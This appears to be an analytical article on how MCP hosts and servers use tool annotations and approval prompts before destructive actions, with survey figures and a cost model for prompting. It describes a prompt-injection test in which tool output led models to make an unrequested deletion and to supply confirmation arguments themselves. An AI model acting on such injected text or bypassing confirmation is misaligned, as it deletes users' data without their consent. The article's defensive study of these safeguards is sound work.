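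Elicitation is rare. In 19 of the 1,000 repositories, a total of 168 tools by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of them refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 fall back on an argument the model can set, so more than three quarters can act without the user's approval.

Some developers expect the host to ask the user for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

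### Most hosts don't ask either

Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step in a default setup. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, among them Cline, Goose and LibreChat. Seven hosts, including Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt the user before ordinary MCP calls. Of the other two, Qwen Code has a language model decide, and OpenAI's Codex CLI decides from the annotations.

`destructiveHint: true` made no difference in the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code. The hosts that prompt would have done so anyway, and the rest ignore the hint. Few open-source hosts use annotations for confirmation prompts, though Model Context Protocol (2026) may be right that this is the most common use of annotations.

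The figure for SDKs is less worrying than it looks, because SDK makers leave approval to whoever builds the application. Of the 16 SDKs, 12 offer either an approval option or a way to run custom code before each call. Ordinary users of a finished application can't be expected to add a missing safeguard, so the 16 applications without one are the greater concern.

A broader survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, gave a similar impression. It classified 1,714 MCP applications on GitHub and found that 638 of them (37.2%) have a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. Another common control was a list or switch that lets users enable servers or tools in advance, and 20.0% of the applications had neither control. A language model did the classifying here too, and people who checked 30 applications by hand agreed with 96.5% of its labels.

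The two studies measured different things, because an application can contain an approval step that is switched off by default. They also describe the chat application 5ire differently. The GitHub survey cites it as one that requests approval before each call, while Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. A setting or a change between versions could explain the difference, or one of the studies could be wrong.

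To test what happens when nobody asks for confirmation, Yao and colleagues connected four SDKs to a small test server with a tool that deletes notes. The user asked for one deletion, but text returned by another tool contained an attacker's instruction to make a second deletion. One of the five low-cost models never made the second deletion. The other four made it in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 to 215 of the 240 runs per model. More capable models might resist the attack better.

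In a third of the runs, the server's only safeguard was its annotation. All 180 injected deletions that models attempted in those runs succeeded, because none of the SDKs acted on the annotation. When the server instead required a confirmation argument, the models supplied it themselves in 127 of the 169 attempts where the attacker's text hadn't mentioned it.

### Codex CLI's rule

Codex CLI skips the prompt if a tool declares that it is not destructive and that it is either read-only or works in a closed domain. The table applies this rule to seven tools.

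| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | Does Codex CLI ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool without annotations | Missing | Missing | Missing | Yes |
| Searches notes | `true` | `false` | Either | No |
| Has a contradictory label | `true` | `true` | Either | Yes |
| Deletes notes | `false` | `true` | Either | Yes |
| Posts comments on a public site | `false` | `false` | `true` | Yes |
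| Adds notes to a private list | `false` | `false` | `false` | No |
| Deletes notes but claims only to add them | `false` | `false` | `false` | No |

The rule handles missing and contradictory labels cautiously. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only. In the test runs without a user present, Codex CLI refused the deletion because nobody could approve it. But Codex CLI can't distinguish the last two tools in the table, because their labels are identical.

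Codex adopted this caution in stages. Before the code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, its test required approval only if a tool explicitly declared `readOnlyHint: false` and was also labelled destructive or open-world. The change made `destructiveHint: true` sufficient by itself, but the test still required no approval for a tool that omitted both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. The specification's pessimistic defaults had no effect on such a tool until Codex's programmers wrote them into the code.

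Codex CLI also has a stricter mode, `writes`, which according to the independent *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) skips the prompt only for tools that declare nothing but read operations. In that mode, the user would get a prompt for both of the last two tools. The user would get one even if a developer had labelled a deletion non-destructive because it seemed harmless, but not if the developer had left `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes, unless the tool was also labelled destructive.

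Agent applications can use the hint for scheduling as well as approval. *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) describes how Codex runs calls marked read-only in parallel to save time, without relaxing its approval rules. A false label could then let two writes collide, even if the user had approved both.

### VS Code and the closed products

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is one of the seven hosts that prompt, but Yao and colleagues note that it exempts tools marked read-only and servers running in a sandbox. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, that exemption belongs to an older way of running agents, the "Local harness", which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. For the replacement, the documentation tells server developers not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants".

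According to the same page, VS Code cancels any question a server tries to ask the user in Autopilot, a mode in which the agent approves its own actions. The page tells developers not to continue the action that needed the answer. Most of the 168 tools that ask by default don't follow that advice.

ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets users connect their own MCP servers, is closer to the specification's defaults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes tools that can write as available subject to the user's confirmation settings. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*, ChatGPT treats a tool as read-only if it has the `readOnlyHint` annotation and treats every other tool as a write action. Write actions need explicit confirmation by default. The user can have ChatGPT remember the answer for the rest of the conversation.

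Judging by their documentation, closed products seem to enforce approval for destructive calls more often than open-source ones. Yao and colleagues used documentation to classify seven closed products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Among the 25 open-source applications, 60.7% of the combinations of application and destructive tool had no enforced approval. Adding the seven closed products lowers the figure to 47.5%, as it would if none of them allowed a destructive call without approval. But nobody outside those companies could check this against the code, and the documentation may leave out exceptions.

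### What a stricter default would change

The 60.7% comes from pairing each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications, weighted to represent the tools that the search program could find. Yao and colleagues then recalculated it under three policies. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, so it shows how often users would face an unnecessary question.

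| Policy | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

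Relaying servers' questions helps little because so few servers send any. If every server required an answer, no destructive tool would run without approval, but most destructive tools would stop working in most applications. Some would refuse to run even after the user had approved the action in the host's own prompt, because a server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts could declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers would need to refuse only when nobody has been asked. The server would then have to decide whether to trust the host's declaration.

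The third policy makes by far the largest practical difference. "Annotated as safe" means that the tool declares itself either read-only or non-destructive, and the host prompts for everything else. Nearly all of the fall from 60.7% to 5.4% comes from that pessimistic default rather than from the hints. Under this policy, a host treats a tool labelled destructive exactly as it treats an unlabelled one, so the figure would stay at 5.4% if every server deleted its `destructiveHint: true` labels.

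A host that prompts before every call lets no destructive call through unapproved, but it also asks about every harmless one. If it skips the prompt for tools with reassuring labels, the share of harmless calls it asks about falls from 100% to 82.6%, and the share of destructive calls that run unapproved rises from zero to 5.4%. The exchange looks poor on these figures alone, but the sample is unfavourable to the hints. The search program generally passed over tools whose names begin with words like "get" or "list", where a read-only label would save the most prompts, so the saving over a whole session is probably larger.

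The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools labelled read-only or non-destructive. This figure may overstate false assurances, since some of the labels may be true. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, and MCP's definition does not necessarily do so. But the figure also leaves out the many destructive tools that the search program failed to flag. With those included, the unapproved share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the calculation assumes that any tool the program missed altogether has no label and so triggers a prompt.

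The calculation also assumes that developers would keep their current labels. They probably wouldn't, because a strict default gives them a reason to add assurances. In Taylor's *Quick Fix*, a developer describes finding all his read-only tools displayed as write tools in ChatGPT. He fixed this by adding `readOnlyHint: true` to each. His labels were true, and this is how the default ought to work. But a developer whose tool does write something can add the same label to remove the prompts. If most hosts adopted the policy, unnecessary prompts would become rarer as honest developers added labels, but the share of destructive tools with a false assurance would probably rise.

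### What people do with too many prompts

The study records whether a person is asked to approve an action, but not whether they read the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 720 needed to go beyond the agent's sandbox, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. A person making the same decisions would have clicked "approve" about a hundred times for every refusal.

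These were mostly shell commands, but users are likely to react similarly to approval prompts for MCP calls. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some users switch to a mode without restrictions, some approve actions they don't understand, and others write exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority inside OpenAI, for example, had allowed every command beginning with `python`. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that it required a click every time the agent used one particular logging tool, and wanted a setting that would approve it silently.

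Hosts let users skip some approval prompts, which reduces the protection that the defaults provide. GitHub (2026) lists "Bypass Approvals" among the permission levels that VS Code users can choose for a session. Codex offers "Allow and remember" for some tools. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an independent guide to Codex CLI, says that Codex stores this approval under the names of the server, connector and tool, without the arguments. If the user chooses this option when approving one message to a colleague, the agent can send other messages to other people through the same tool for the rest of the session without further approval.

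All of this makes 5.4% an optimistic estimate of what the policy would achieve in use.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

An illustrative calculation shows what a host would need to know to prompt users less often without taking foolish risks. Suppose a tool's label declares a call safe. Let p be the chance that the call does harm anyway, H the cost of that harm in dollars, d the chance that a person who saw the prompt would catch the problem, and c the cost of asking, also in dollars.

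If the host skips the prompt, the expected loss is p × H. If it asks, it pays c, and harm still gets through whenever the person misses it, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × H. Skipping is cheaper only if:

p × d × H < c

Suppose p = 0.001, d = 0.5 and c = $0.20, which is about 24 seconds of time for somebody who earns $30 an hour. If the possible harm H is $100, the prompt prevents an expected loss of 5 cents but costs 20 cents, so the host should skip it. If H is $10,000, the prompt prevents an expected loss of $5, so the host should ask. The prompt's cost equals the expected loss it prevents when H is $400.

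None of these numbers comes from a measurement. The 5.4% is the share of destructive pairs that would still run without approval, so it is not an estimate of p, which depends on how many calls declared safe are harmful. Most calls to a mislabelled tool may also be ones the user wanted, and those do no harm. A host could estimate p for a particular server from that server's record or from tests of its labels.

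The value of p can also change for the same tool. If the agent has just read an email from a stranger, an attacker is more likely to have prompted its next call. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the break-even harm falls from $400 to $8, even though the tool's label hasn't changed.

Fatigue works in the opposite direction by lowering d. Suppose that after a hundred prompts the user catches only one problem in twenty, so d is 0.05. The break-even harm rises to $4,000, and a $1,000 harm that would have justified a prompt in the morning no longer does. The call is as risky as before, but the user now catches too few problems to make the prompt worth showing. The host would do better to ask less often about small things or to use a control that doesn't depend on the user's attention.

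The formula can't be used without H, and the hints don't supply it because they carry no amounts. With a false `readOnlyHint: true`, a tool for a household shopping list might delete a list that takes two minutes to retype, while a payroll tool might change what 300 people are paid. An administrator who knows which server holds the payroll can set a high H for it and keep the prompt, even though the tool is labeled safe.
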